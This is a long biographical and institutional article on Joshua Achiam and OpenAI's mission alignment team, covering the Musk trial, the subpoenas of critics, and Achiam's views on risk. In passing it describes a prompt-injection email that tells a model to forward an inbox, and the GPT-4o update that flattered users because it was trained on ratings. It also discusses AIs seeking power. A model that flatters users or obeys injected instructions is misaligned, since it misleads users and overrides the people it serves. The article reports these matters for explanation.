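# Joshua Achiam and OpenAI's mission alignment team, 2024–2026

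## Achiam, OpenAI's mission and the appointment of September 2024

Joshua Achiam is an AI safety researcher who worked at OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind ChatGPT, from 2017 to July 2026. On 25 September 2024 he became its head of mission alignment, a new post. OpenAI used "mission alignment" to mean keeping the company's conduct in line with its stated purpose and helping staff and the public understand that purpose. Outsiders easily confuse this with alignment research, the technical work of making AI systems follow human intent and values, which is closer to Achiam's earlier work. OpenAI broke up his team in early 2026 and gave him the title of chief futurist, which he held until he left.

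### The mission and the company

OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. Its 2018 charter, a statement of principles, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The mission alone would permit almost anything that brings a useful technology closer, but the charter adds further commitments. In it, OpenAI accepted a primary duty to humanity and promised to minimise conflicts of interest among employees and stakeholders that could hinder broad benefit, and to avoid uses of AGI that harm people or concentrate power unduly.

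OpenAI's most unusual promise was to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project shared its values, took safety seriously and came close to AGI first. OpenAI feared that the last stage of AGI development would turn into a race with no time for precautions. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". Yet the company also held that it had to stay at the cutting edge, since policy work and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. That position is in tension with the promise, because a laboratory that believes it must lead in order to have influence always has a reason to keep racing. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2026), restated the mission in *Our principles* in April 2026, he left out the promise to stop competing. He wrote that he expected periods in which OpenAI would need to work with governments and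 other AGI developers on serious safety problems before going further.

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory, and in 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary under its control to pay for larger research. In October 2025 it converted the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a company with a duty to advance a stated mission as well as make money. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit kept 26% of the shares and the right to appoint and replace the corporation's directors, though nearly all of the nonprofit's own directors also sit on the corporation's board. By June 2026 the company was valued at $852 billion, and O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* that it had taken the first formal step towards selling shares to the public.

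### Achiam's route to OpenAI

Achiam came to AI from physics. In a talk that OpenAI (2026) published in February 2026, he said that early in his career he had hoped to help bring about faster-than-light space travel. He took degrees in physics and aerospace engineering at the University of Florida. Around 2013, while applying to graduate schools, he decided that artificial intelligence might solve the problems he cared about sooner than five years of mathematics in isolation would. He went to the University of California, Berkeley, for a doctorate in electrical engineering and computer sciences, just as researchers were noticing that deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks) worked.

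His field there was reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. 吕 (2026), a reporter for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, adds in *OpenAI首席未来学家宣布离职，商业化与安全路线裂痕加剧* that he studied under Pieter Abbeel, a prominent figure in the field, and worked on safe exploration. Such a system has to make errors to learn, and safe exploration aims to prevent the dangerous ones.

He joined OpenAI as an intern in mid-2017, at 25, and became a full-time employee that December. He worked on safety research, at first on the technical side, and also produced Spinning Up in Deep RL, teaching materials for people new to deep reinforcement learning. By his own account, he came to think that some safety questions have no algorithmic answer because they depend on which risks a society is willing to accept. That change of interest partly explains why a researcher with his training would take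 a job about a company's mission.

### The 2018 exchange with Elon Musk

Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went to trial in 2026. Musk, a co-founder who had put $38 million into OpenAI, contended that they had turned a charity into a means of enriching insiders. He testified that he was a leading advocate for AI safety, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). On 13 May, the last day of evidence on liability, Achiam told the jury about an episode from his first years at the company that fit poorly with Musk's description of himself.

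In 2018 Musk stepped down from OpenAI's board and spoke at an all-hands meeting. Nearly all of the 50 or 60 employees attended, Local News Matters reported from the trial. Altman asked Musk a few questions, then let the staff ask theirs. Musk said he was leaving because of a conflict of interest, since his car company, Tesla, was about to speed up its own AI work and would be recruiting the same engineers. By Achiam's account, Musk also said he was unhappy with OpenAI's progress against Google's DeepMind laboratory and wanted to go his own way and move faster.

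Several safety staff asked what would happen if Musk set off a race to AGI. Achiam joined in and told Musk that such a race was an "unsafe proposition". He argued that it would be reckless to build AGI without first making sure it was safe, because so much about it was still unknown. Achiam testified that Musk became defensive and called him a jackass.

Musk had denied calling anyone a jackass, though he testified that he might have said something friendly like "don't be a jackass", according to Lopatto's (2026) live coverage for The Verge. Achiam answered that "this was not friendly" and that Musk was upset at the challenge. At the next all-hands meeting, two colleagues, Dario Amodei (later a founder of the rival company Anthropic) and David Luan, gave Achiam a small gold statue of a donkey's rear end. It was inscribed with a message to never stop "being a jackass for safety", as quoted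 in Wired's *OpenAI Brings Its Ass to Court*. An OpenAI lawyer handed the statue to the judge, but the company did not introduce it during Achiam's testimony.

The trophy is strong evidence that a clash took place and that the word came up. It doesn't show what tone Musk took, and for the rest of the conversation the jury had the memory of Achiam, who had a stake in the outcome. Under cross-examination he agreed that his equity in OpenAI was worth more than $10 million; Lopatto reported that he held millions of dollars in shares and had already sold more than $10 million worth. He also warmly supported Altman and Brockman, and said that the company was deeply committed to safety and to its mission. This doesn't make his story false, but it does make his testimony better evidence of what he thought about racing in 2018 than of how OpenAI behaved afterwards.

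Achiam's position on racing matched OpenAI's. He told Musk he was worried about building AGI in a hurry and leaving safety for later. The same worry is behind the promise to stop competing that OpenAI made in its charter, published the same year.

The advisory jury found after two hours that Musk had sued too late, and the judge adopted that verdict and dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Fortune (2026) pointed out that the jurors did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding purpose. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

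### OpenAI's long-term safety staff in 2024

By the time Achiam took up the mission alignment post, OpenAI had lost many of the people who worked on the risks of AGI. The main group was the Superalignment team, which worked on controlling systems more capable than all humans combined. Its two heads, the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Within days OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its work into broader research, as Fortune (2024) reported on 17 May, citing Bloomberg.

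More departures followed over the summer. In August Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had quit in April, told Goldman (2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*) that, by his estimate, about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on AGI safety at the company remained. He described the losses as uncoordinated, with "people sort of individually giving up". He thought the company had moved towards products, and that people who focused mainly on AGI safety had lost standing since November 2023, when the board fired and then reinstated Altman and lost three safety-minded members. He also described a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research about the risks of AGI.

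The estimate comes from one critic, Kokotajlo, who made it four months after leaving. But Goldman names eight people who had left, besides Sutskever and Leike, and those ten would account for most of a fall of 14. The bigger uncertainty is what the count covers. Kokotajlo was counting people concerned with future, far more capable systems, so his figures leave out the staff who worked on the safety of existing models. He also acknowledged that some former members of Superalignment had moved to teams where they could continue similar projects. The drop therefore measures one kind of expertise and doesn't show that all safety work at OpenAI halved.

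An OpenAI spokesperson told Goldman that the company was proud of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems". It had set up a safety and security committee in May, and in August it added Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who works on AI security, to its board. The well-known researchers Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun saw little to regret because they considered the fear of AGI overblown. That is a reasonable position for anyone who shares their view of the risk, but it was an awkward one for OpenAI, whose own charter warned of the danger of a hasty race.

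### The appointment

On Wednesday 25 September 2024, Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, said she was leaving. Bob McGrew, the chief research officer, and Barret Zoph, a vice president of research, announced their departures the same day. Hetzner (2024), in *Sam Altman says it’s relentless and all-consuming to run OpenAI*, reported that Altman posted his note to staff on social media and called the exits amicable and uncoordinated. Most of the note's practical content was a list of who would now do what, including a new head of research, a new chief information security officer and the continuing product leaders.

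Achiam's job was on that list. In the passage Telangana Today printed, Altman wrote that Achiam would work across the company to "get all pieces (and culture) right" so that OpenAI would be "in a place to succeed at the mission". The role was very broad, but Altman mentioned no research programme and no authority over what the company released. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* describes the team's original purpose as promoting the company's mission.

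When Achiam was appointed, OpenAI was working on plans to end the nonprofit's control of the business while raising money at a reported valuation of $150 billion. A spokesman said the nonprofit was "core" to the mission and would continue to exist, and in the end it kept its control. Much of the long-term safety group had just left, and three senior managers were now leaving too. Giving a post with "mission" in its title to a safety researcher who had been there for seven years would have been a sensible way to reassure staff who had joined for the mission. This is an inference from the dates, and Altman did not present the appointment as an answer to the safety departures.

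Four weeks later, a second group concerned with the long term came to an end. Miles Brundage, the senior advisor for AGI readiness, announced on 23 October that he was leaving after more than six years. His AGI Readiness team had advised executives and the board on how prepared OpenAI and the rest of the world were to handle increasingly powerful systems. Teams he led had also started the company's programme of outside testers who probe its models for weaknesses, and had driven its first several system cards, the reports on a model's risks that OpenAI publishes alongside it. In *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next*, Brundage wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading laboratory was ready for AGI, and that the world was not ready either. He did not think OpenAI's leadership would find this view controversial. He left open the separate question of whether the company was on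 track to be ready in time.

Brundage's reasons for leaving were milder than some of the coverage suggested. Fortune (2024) wrote that OpenAI had increasingly restricted what he could say in published research. In his post, Brundage calls some limits on publishing reasonable for a company and mentions that he helped write OpenAI's policies on them, but says that for him "the constraints have become too much". He also wanted to be less biased, and thought people were justifiably suspicious of policy ideas from inside the industry.

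Quartz reported the news as the disbanding of the team. Brundage wrote that the economic researchers would move under Ronnie Chatterji, the new chief economist, and that the other members would join various other teams. He also wrote that he was working closely with Achiam on "transfer of some projects to the Mission Alignment team he is building", but did not say which projects or whether anyone would move with them. Achiam's team thus took over part of the work of a group that had advised the board directly.

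## What mission alignment meant, and how it differed from alignment research and model behavior

Alignment researchers study whether a model does what people intend. Suppose a firm uses an AI model to handle its email, and an attacker sends a message with hidden instructions to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. The researcher wants to know whether the model will still follow the firm's instructions, and how to train it to do so. At OpenAI, a technical Alignment team does this work. The job posting *Researcher, Alignment* describes the aim as AI that can "robustly follow human intent", even when someone is trying to subvert it or the stakes are high. People in this role turn vague worries about a model into experiments by forming a hypothesis, building a test or a change in training, and deciding what the results support. Another OpenAI posting, *Researcher, Alignment Science*, is for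 a team that trains models to work out what a user is really asking for, check what they did and report their limitations honestly.

Model behavior is the design of how a model talks to people. Suppose a user shows ChatGPT a weak business plan and asks for an opinion. The model can call the plan brilliant or explain politely why the business will probably lose money. Both replies follow the user's instruction, so the designers have to decide how warm and frank the model should be. This work overlaps with alignment research. When a model tells people what they want to hear, that is a flaw in its manner, but it is also a failure to be honest, and honesty is one of the Alignment Science team's stated aims.

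Mission alignment was about the company's conduct. If OpenAI considers ending its nonprofit's control of the business or sending legal demands to its critics, someone has to ask whether that decision serves humanity. Experiments on models can't answer that question, because the owner of a model that resists every attack and never flatters anyone could still use it to enrich a few people or concentrate power.

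### Mistaken descriptions of the team

The title was easy to misread. It had "alignment" in it, and the man who held it had spent years on technical safety.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, mistook Achiam for OpenAI's head of alignment within weeks of the appointment. In October 2024 he apologised for this and for a hasty reading of Achiam's views on AI risk. He wrote that leading alignment and leading mission alignment both mattered but were very different jobs. The correction was important because, if Achiam had been running alignment research, his opinion of which dangers were realistic would have directly affected what OpenAI's researchers prepared for.

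The same confusion came back in February 2026, when OpenAI broke up the mission alignment team, which had seven employees by Platformer's count. TechCrunch described Achiam's group with wording from a job posting for the technical Alignment team, a separate and much larger group that tries to make OpenAI's models obey people even when the models are under attack. A reader would naturally think OpenAI had closed that larger group.

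Other outlets described the team similarly. Panda (2026), in *OpenAI restructures mission alignment team, appoints Joshua Achiam as ‘Chief Futurist’*, explained the team's purpose in terms of the company's AI models. Data Phoenix's *OpenAI names Josh Achiam its chief futurist* came closer. It credited the team with "some aspects of safe and trustworthy AI development", but its example, keeping OpenAI's internal operations consistent with the mission, was mission alignment in the proper sense. 吕, writing in Chinese, translated the team's name as a phrase meaning "goal alignment" and wrote that its former members were still doing alignment-related work. According to Data Phoenix, OpenAI's spokesperson had said only that they were doing similar work.

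### Remit, reporting line and powers

OpenAI's descriptions of the job don't quite agree. In a September 2024 note, Altman gave Achiam the task of getting the company's parts and culture right, which suggests a role in changing how OpenAI behaved. The biography that accompanies OpenAI's *Event Replay* (2026), a recording of a public talk by Achiam, says he supports the company in "defining and evangelizing the mission". When the team ended, OpenAI called it "a support function to help employees and the public understand our mission", in a statement quoted by Data Phoenix. This last description is the most modest, and OpenAI had a reason at the time to make the loss sound small. But the biography supports a similar reading, and OpenAI published it to introduce Achiam to an audience, when it had no loss to explain. The team probably did more to explain the mission and give advice than to correct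 OpenAI's behavior.

In the talk, Achiam named three subjects that had taken up much of his time as head: how AI might affect international security, how philanthropies could use AI to help people, and the search for new classes of risk that "might go beyond present-day safety frameworks". A safety framework is a company's written plan for testing its models for listed dangers, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and for responding to worrying results, so a danger that isn't listed can go untested.

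A paper on international security gives some idea of what this thinking looked like. Achiam wrote it with Anna Makanju, Jason Pruet, Jonathan Reiber and others at OpenAI. The company presented it in February 2026, in the same newsletter issue as *Introducing Our Chief Futurist*, in which Achiam announced his next job. Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, summarised the paper's argument there. Governments are used to managing risks such as nuclear escalation and the spread of biological weapons separately, but AI affects all of them by speeding up planning, discovery and forecasting. Experts also disagree so widely about how fast AI will advance that the uncertainty is itself dangerous, because states may misjudge each other. This risk falls outside the usual lists. However, OpenAI presented the paper as work of the new role, so it is weak evidence of what the mission alignment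 team produced.

Public accounts of the team don't credit it with any paper, standard or model assessment. While he led it, Achiam spoke in public on the challenge of what he calls the Intelligence Age, including at The Curve, a 2025 conference. 秦盛 (2026), in an article for the Chinese outlet The Paper reposted on ScienceNet, wrote that Achiam had also worked with senior executives, including the head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, to promote government regulation in keeping with the mission. The article cites unnamed foreign media for this.

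Altman wrote in his September 2024 note that Achiam would report to him, as would the heads of research, security and product. This gave Achiam access to the person who made the decisions, which may matter more to an adviser than a large staff, but it did not give him the authority to make any himself.

No reliable source shows that Achiam or his team could delay or stop a release. Only 吕 suggests that they could, writing that Achiam lost the right to review new products before launch when he became chief futurist. 吕 gives no source for this, and neither Altman's note nor OpenAI's biography supports it. 吕 may have assumed that a head of "alignment" must have had such a power. In September 2024, OpenAI said that a separate body, the board's safety and security committee, could delay a launch until its concerns were met. Johannes Heidecke, not Achiam, led day-to-day safety work on the models.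 He left in 2026 after two years as head of safety systems, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*.

Achiam's description of his influence fits the role of an adviser. In the talk, weeks after he changed jobs, he said he liked to join the company's discussions about how its technology would appear in the world and "give my two cents" on behalf of the public interest. When he saw a risk, he tried to encourage OpenAI to take it seriously.

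### The subpoenas of 2025

The clearest test of the role came in October 2025, over a decision unrelated to how a model behaves. Encode, a policy nonprofit with three full-time employees, had criticised OpenAI's plan to restructure and worked on SB 53, a California law that requires developers of the most advanced models to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents to the state. It had also filed an amicus brief, an outsider's submission to a court, supporting some of Musk's arguments in his lawsuit against OpenAI.

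In August, while legislators were still debating the bill, a sheriff's deputy brought a subpoena from OpenAI to the home of Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, as he and his wife sat down to dinner. Calvin kept quiet until the governor had signed the law, then published his account on 10 October. *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law* (Goldman, 2025) reported it the same day. Calvin accused OpenAI of using the Musk case as a pretext to intimidate its critics. He wrote that Musk did not fund Encode and had never spoken to it. A request to Encode about Musk might have been made in good faith, but OpenAI had also demanded Calvin's private messages with legislators, college students and former OpenAI employees.

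Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, described a similar experience. OpenAI had served him at his home in Oklahoma, asking for everything he had on its governance and investors. He wrote that in practice this meant a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee his group had talked to about the restructuring. If OpenAI had just asked whether Musk paid him, he said, he would have answered "man I wish".

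Achiam responded that day in a public thread, which Mowshowitz reprinted in *OpenAI #15*. He stressed that the views were his own, said he was possibly risking his whole career, and wrote that "this doesn't seem great". He described his role as something like a "public advocate" and said he would be remiss to stay silent. He set aside the merits of SB 53 and praised Calvin for speaking up. He wrote that Musk was "certainly out to get us", but that OpenAI could fight him on what was already public.

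Most of the thread was about how a company goes wrong. Achiam recalled what he considered OpenAI's worst crisis so far, in 2024, when it emerged that departing employees had to promise not to criticise the company or risk losing their equity. Daniel Kokotajlo had refused to be silenced, and Achiam called him heroic for it. OpenAI then admitted and corrected the mistake. Achiam concluded that the company could lose all trust if it even seemed to be targeting "the little guy", and that it must not become "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one". He argued that power goes wrong through many small borderline choices that nobody resists, and he offered the thread as his own resistance to one of them.

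Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, defended the subpoenas. He found it odd that a safety group would side with Musk, and said that Encode had not fully disclosed its funding. OpenAI wanted to know whether a competitor was behind the group, he said. He added that subpoenas were a routine way to gather facts and did not imply guilt, and that deputies often worked part-time delivering legal papers for law firms. He denied that OpenAI had opposed SB 53. He published the requests so that people could judge them for themselves.

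The published text of the requests weakened Kwon's case. Some of the nine requests to Encode were about Musk, including a fairly narrow one about donations from him. But another sought "All Documents and Communications concerning SB 53 or its potential impact on OpenAI", and mentioned dealings with Musk as an example of what to hand over, not as a limit. Others covered all of Encode's funders and all its documents on OpenAI's governance. Kwon replied that "all" was standard opening language, which the lawyers on each side then negotiate down. That is a fair point about litigation in general, but Calvin wrote that OpenAI never answered Encode's formal objection, so the narrowing does not seem to have happened here.

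Michael Page, a former litigator who had worked at OpenAI, raised a bigger problem. He accepted that OpenAI, having accused Musk of harassing it, was entitled to relevant information from outsiders if its requests were narrow and well founded. But filing an amicus brief does not make an organisation a party to the case, and Encode's brief already contained information about its funding. Three other recipients, The Midas Project, LASST and Eko, had filed no brief. All four had taken part in campaigns against the restructuring. Page had worked with several of them and was hardly neutral, but his argument rests on court filings and the wording of the requests, which anyone can check. Timothy Lee, a journalist, said he had covered such cases for 20 years and had never heard of a company behaving this way. He thought aggressive lawyers might have acted without much supervision, but doubted that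 this was any better.

Kwon's claim about the bill also needs qualifying. OpenAI had written to the governor's office asking California to treat a company as compliant if it had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined a framework such as the European Union's code of practice. Kwon called this harmonising the rules, while Calvin argued that it could have exempted OpenAI and other large developers from the law's main requirements.

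Achiam's protest had no visible effect on the company's position. In a second public reply, Kwon again defended the subpoenas. The period for gathering evidence had ended by then, so OpenAI had little left to withdraw, but it could have apologised or promised tighter control of its lawyers. Kwon did neither, and there is no public sign that OpenAI later did either. In 2024, by contrast, the company had changed course once the agreements became public.

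The episode suggests that Achiam's job gave him no authority over legal tactics. If he could have had the subpoenas withdrawn, he would hardly have needed to criticise them publicly under his own name. Whether he had a say beforehand is less clear, because his thread doesn't mention whether anyone consulted him or whether he objected privately. It is also unclear what his fear for his career shows about OpenAI. Mowshowitz, a harsh critic of the subpoenas, didn't hold that fear against the company, because he thought it reasonable for a company to expect employees not to air its faults without permission. Achiam was still head of mission alignment in the months that followed, and OpenAI evidently tolerated his criticism, at least for a time, without doing what he asked.

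### The model behavior team and Joanne Jang

By the time of the subpoenas, OpenAI had already reorganised the staff who worked on how its models behaved. In April 2025 the company had withdrawn an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model, within days of releasing it because it flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. OpenAI traced the fault partly to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to rate agreement highly, so a model trained on their ratings learns to agree with them. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but the company released it anyway because users who tried it liked it.

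In August it had the opposite problem. OpenAI launched GPT-5, which it said was less prone to flattery, and many users found the model cold. Some had grown attached to GPT-4o and wanted it back. OpenAI restored the older model for paying customers and made GPT-5 warmer. Some users may see flattery in a response that others find warm, so a team designing a personality for hundreds of millions of people cannot satisfy everyone with a single setting.

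That same month the chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff in a memo that the Model Behavior team, about 14 researchers, would join Post Training, the larger group that turns a model into a usable product after its initial, general training. The team would now report to the head of Post Training, Max Schwarzer. TechCrunch obtained the memo and first reported the changes in September 2025, and an OpenAI spokesperson confirmed them to TechCrunch. Other sites reposted or rewrote the article, including Ammon News in *OpenAI reorganizes research team behind ChatGPT’s personality* and TechBriefly in *OpenAI merges Model Behavior team into Post Training* (2025).

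Joanne Jang, who had founded and led the team, did not go with it. She stayed at OpenAI to build a new research group, OAI Labs, for "inventing and prototyping new interfaces for how people collaborate with AI". No report connects either change with Achiam's team.

According to News Flow's *OpenAI reorganizes research team behind ChatGPT’s personality*, a summary of the TechCrunch story, the merger was meant to bring work on personality closer to model development. The GPT-4o update supports this reasoning. The flattery came from a choice made in post-training, and people who understand flattery can do more about such a choice if they work alongside the people who make it than if they see only the finished model. The drawback is a loss of independence. Post Training has to make models that people like using, and the April update had done well by that measure. A researcher who thinks a popular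 model flatters too much must now persuade a manager who is also responsible for making it popular. This objection is weaker because a separate team had not prevented the April release either. But OpenAI had overruled testers' doubts before that launch, so more expertise inside Post Training would help only if Schwarzer and Chen were willing to hold back a model that users liked.

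## Achiam's views on AI risk and who should decide what is safe

Achiam came to believe that society has to decide how much danger to accept, and that engineers can then build systems that stay within that limit. His early research dealt with how to build such systems.

### Constrained Policy Optimization

A factory robot that learns by trial and error in pursuit of a reward could injure people nearby. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, added a cost for dangerous behavior alongside the usual reward. The system then has to solve this problem:

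maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

Here π is the policy, the rule the system uses to choose its actions. J(π) is the total reward the policy earns on average, with later rewards counting slightly less than earlier ones. J_C(π) is the average total cost, calculated the same way. The designers choose the limit d, and they can set several costs, each with its own limit.

Suppose a robot arm can work at three speeds. At high speed it assembles 100 parts an hour and causes five minor collisions on average. At medium speed it assembles 80 parts with two collisions, and at low speed 50 parts with half a collision. If d, the limit on average collisions per hour, is 2, the best permitted choice is medium speed. If the designers lower d to 1, the best choice is low speed, and if they raise it to 5, it is high speed. The mathematics is correct in each case, but it doesn't show whether two collisions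 an hour are acceptable to the people who work beside the arm.

The algorithm learns in small steps. At each one it estimates the reward and cost of policies close to the current one, then picks the best of those that appear to stay within d. Because it works from estimates, it can overshoot. Achiam and colleagues proved that the expected cost after a step exceeds d by at most

√(2δ) · γ · ε / (1 − γ)²

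where δ limits the size of the step, γ is the weight on each moment relative to the one before, and ε measures how far the new policy's choices could shift the expected cost. If δ is 0.01, ε is 0.1 and γ is 0.9, the overshoot is at most about 1.3. If γ is 0.99, the bound rises to 140. On paper, then, the guarantee is weak for systems that look far ahead, although the algorithm did enforce its limits in experiments with simulated robots that learned to move around.

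### Who sets the limit

In a talk that OpenAI published in February 2026, Achiam called safety sociotechnical, meaning that it is a property of both a technology and the whole society using it. He suggested that people might decide what is safe by telling each other which outcomes they feel good or bad about and gradually turning this into "specifications that everyone agrees on", which engineers then build into the technology. In the 2017 formula, this would mean that society chooses the costs and sets d. That connection is an inference, since Achiam didn't mention the 2017 paper in the talk, but he contrasted negotiation with "an algorithmic implementation of a safety method".

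Achiam had been asking for specifications for years. In December 2022 he complained that almost nobody in AGI alignment considered writing a specification the most important task, according to Mowshowitz's *Joshua Achiam Public Statement Analysis* (2024), a collection of Achiam's posts with critical comments. In April 2023 Achiam said engineers should work through each field in which AI will make decisions and ask, for example, how to keep it from causing a financial wipeout or favouring a political side. They could then turn the answers into training objectives. Mowshowitz objected that customers instead want a general agent that takes on loosely described tasks in any field.

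Achiam also didn't explain in the talk who would represent whom in the negotiation, or who would settle disagreements, though large societies rarely agree unanimously on anything. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), a paper mainly about military AI, shares his premise that acceptable levels of harm need democratic deliberation, but argues that AI companies and safety organisations have already taken over the decision. This objection is awkward for someone in Achiam's job because, until society reaches an agreement, the companies selling AI models set the models' limits by default.

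Mowshowitz thinks the negotiation is premature because nobody yet knows what there will be to share out, and nobody could credibly bargain for each side. He would first make sure that humans survive and stay in control, and leave the choice of values for later. In July 2023, Achiam had called this position the "ultimate cop out", arguing that researchers who don't try to understand human values in all their variety don't know what they are protecting. Mowshowitz replied that people can learn how to give an AI values before they know which ones they will choose. He is probably right about the technique, but a company has to decide now what its current models will refuse, so at least some of the choice can't wait.

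Achiam's example of successful negotiation was industrial pollution. Factories made cities dirty and their residents ill, and then society identified the problem, argued about it and set standards. People could learn from that damage, but they can't learn from a catastrophe that leaves few survivors, and they may not have time to learn from smaller ones. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI could pack a century of technological progress into a few years, with hard-to-reverse decisions coming in quick succession.

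The 2017 formula has a related weakness because it limits average harm. Suppose a machine does no harm on 999 days and causes a fatal accident on the thousandth, which the designers give a harm score of 1,000. Its average score is 1 a day, so it passes a limit of 2. The designers could score deaths much higher or give them a separate limit near zero, but only if they had thought of the accident beforehand. Society would likewise have to negotiate much stricter limits for irreversible harms before it had experienced them.

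By Achiam's account, the public is not well prepared for this. In *The Challenge of the Intelligence Age*, a January 2025 thread that became a talk at The Curve that October, Achiam found it "extremely strange" that more people did not know about the coming changes or fully believe in them. People may accept too much risk if they haven't heard of a danger, or give up useful technology if they have heard only alarming stories. Achiam wants wider public discussion, informed by experts but without a "cult of expertise". But the public depends on AI companies for much of what it knows about their unreleased models, and those companies have a stake in what is judged safe.

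### Extinction risk, effective altruism and pausing AI

Achiam checked a draft of Mowshowitz's collection for major errors, which doesn't mean that he accepted the criticisms.

Achiam considered human extinction through AI possible, but thought the most feared version very unlikely. He put the probability that everyone would be dead within ten years at one in a million, an estimate that Mowshowitz reads as covering the years to 2032. For the next 100 years he would say only that it was "much less than 100%". He also wrote a thread of advice to effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to do the most good with its resources and often gives priority to AI risk. He thought the movement was too dysfunctional to seek power. He added that anyone who saw at least a 5–10% chance that AGI would immediately and intentionally kill everyone was "absolutely not thinking clearly". On 12 November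 2022 he described the timelines and probabilities people were claiming as "way, way out of connection to reality".

The one-in-a-million figure covers the death of every human by a certain date, while the 5–10% that Achiam rejected covers a deliberate act by an AI. Neither includes a future in which people survive but permanently lose control. He took other dangers more seriously. For instance, people might ask a helpful, obedient AGI to solve a scientific problem, then use the solution to build a superweapon. This could happen without any failure of alignment, which may be why he put so much emphasis on the society around the technology.

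In April 2023 Achiam called extinction risk "real, even if unlikely", and said that physical limits largely ruled out a "hard take off", a sudden leap to vastly superhuman AI. In March 2024 he called "total doomerism" baseless and unconcerned optimism "jarring and indefensible".

Achiam's *Two Opposing Views on AGI Safety* traces the disagreement to two ideas from physics. In chaos theory, tiny disturbances can change everything that follows. If AGI is like that, a few actions in a short period around its arrival could decide the whole future. In statistical mechanics, the average behavior of a huge number of particles is predictable whatever any one of them does. If AGI is like that instead, one bad system matters less than how people generally build and use thousands of them. Buteau's *Lessons from Joshua Achiam* reports that Achiam leans towards the second, more gradual view, which fits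 his rejection of a hard take-off.

Mowshowitz found the one-in-a-million estimate alarming, even for such a narrow event, because it allowed almost no chance that Achiam was wrong about how AI works. Arithmetic supports this objection. If Achiam was 99.9% sure of his general picture, and the chance of extinction was 1% if that picture was wrong, the remaining doubt alone would give a probability of one in 100,000, ten times Achiam's estimate. Mowshowitz also objected to Achiam's advice to discuss the likelihood of particular scenarios, because adding up only the disasters people can describe treats every other future as safe.

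In 2021 Achiam wrote that AI developers would "get there" if they adopted the safety practices of other engineering professions, such as identifying hazards and ranking them openly. Mowshowitz agreed that these practices were necessary but thought they were insufficient for a threat this different. Engineers in older fields have learned much of what they know from accidents, so their practices are likely to help least with a danger that people have only one chance to prevent.

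Achiam also questioned instrumental convergence, the idea that an AI with almost any goal will seek power and resources because they are useful for most goals. In March 2023 he pointed out that one can write the permitted means into any goal. An AI whose goal is to fetch coffee by walking to the kitchen and pouring a cup has no reason to take over the kitchen. He argued that nobody knew whether harmless or dangerous goals were more common. Mowshowitz replied that more power usually helps with the large, difficult tasks people will want done. Achiam was right that the idea needed evidence. But the goals people give their agents matter more than the full range of conceivable goals, and customers usually want an agent that finds its own means.

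A month later Achiam made a stronger point against some safety researchers. He said they were preparing for an AI that takes power by force or stealth, but that it "won't have to take what it is given freely", because businesses want AI to make decisions with little supervision. Mowshowitz agreed. Achiam then concluded that humans and AI were unlikely to fight over resources, since both sides would be eager to collaborate. Mowshowitz thought such a fight would start in exactly this way, with everyone sending out an agent to compete for resources on their behalf. His objection is strong, because a person who willingly gives an agent control of a bank account can still lose out to other people's agents.

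In the collection, Achiam discusses pausing AI only to attack one proposal. In March 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned of extinction from AI, called in Time for an international halt to large training runs. He wrote that states should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Achiam called this "a direct call for violence" and predicted that Yudkowsky would get AI researchers murdered. The researcher Richard Ngo answered that anyone who wants the police to enforce the law also favours violence in that sense, and that Achiam was spreading the idea he wanted to suppress. Achiam denied that he had misunderstood. Mowshowitz sided with Ngo because all laws and treaties ultimately rely on force.

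Ngo's comparison is a good response to the charge that Yudkowsky was encouraging murder. It is a weaker defence of the proposal, because Yudkowsky would also have used force against countries that had never signed the agreement, and few treaties are enforced that way. Achiam was reacting to the enforcement, so his reaction doesn't show whether he would have supported a pause that did not depend on airstrikes.

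### AGI in hindsight and its effects on society

By 2026 Achiam was saying that AGI was close. In the talk he used the charter's definition and named three remaining gaps: models were still worse than people at many less common tasks, could not work alone for long enough, and learned too little from experience. He thought all three were closing. On the second gap, he cited the evaluation group METR's estimates of how long a task a model can finish with a 50% chance of success. The figure was then five to ten hours and doubling about every seven months. At that rate it would reach roughly 54 to 108 hours in two years, or between one and three working weeks, though a model that fails half the time would still need close supervision.

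In *OpenAI's Joshua Achiam*, an interview posted in August, Achiam and Jaffee (2026) discussed whether society had already crossed the AGI threshold without noticing. Achiam expected people to look back "within a couple of years" and agree that AI had crossed it, perhaps without being able to say when. If he is right, any rule that depends on AGI's arrival will be hard to apply. For example, OpenAI's promise to stop competing was meant to apply when another project was about two years from success, but people are unlikely to recognise that point if they can't identify the threshold even after passing it.

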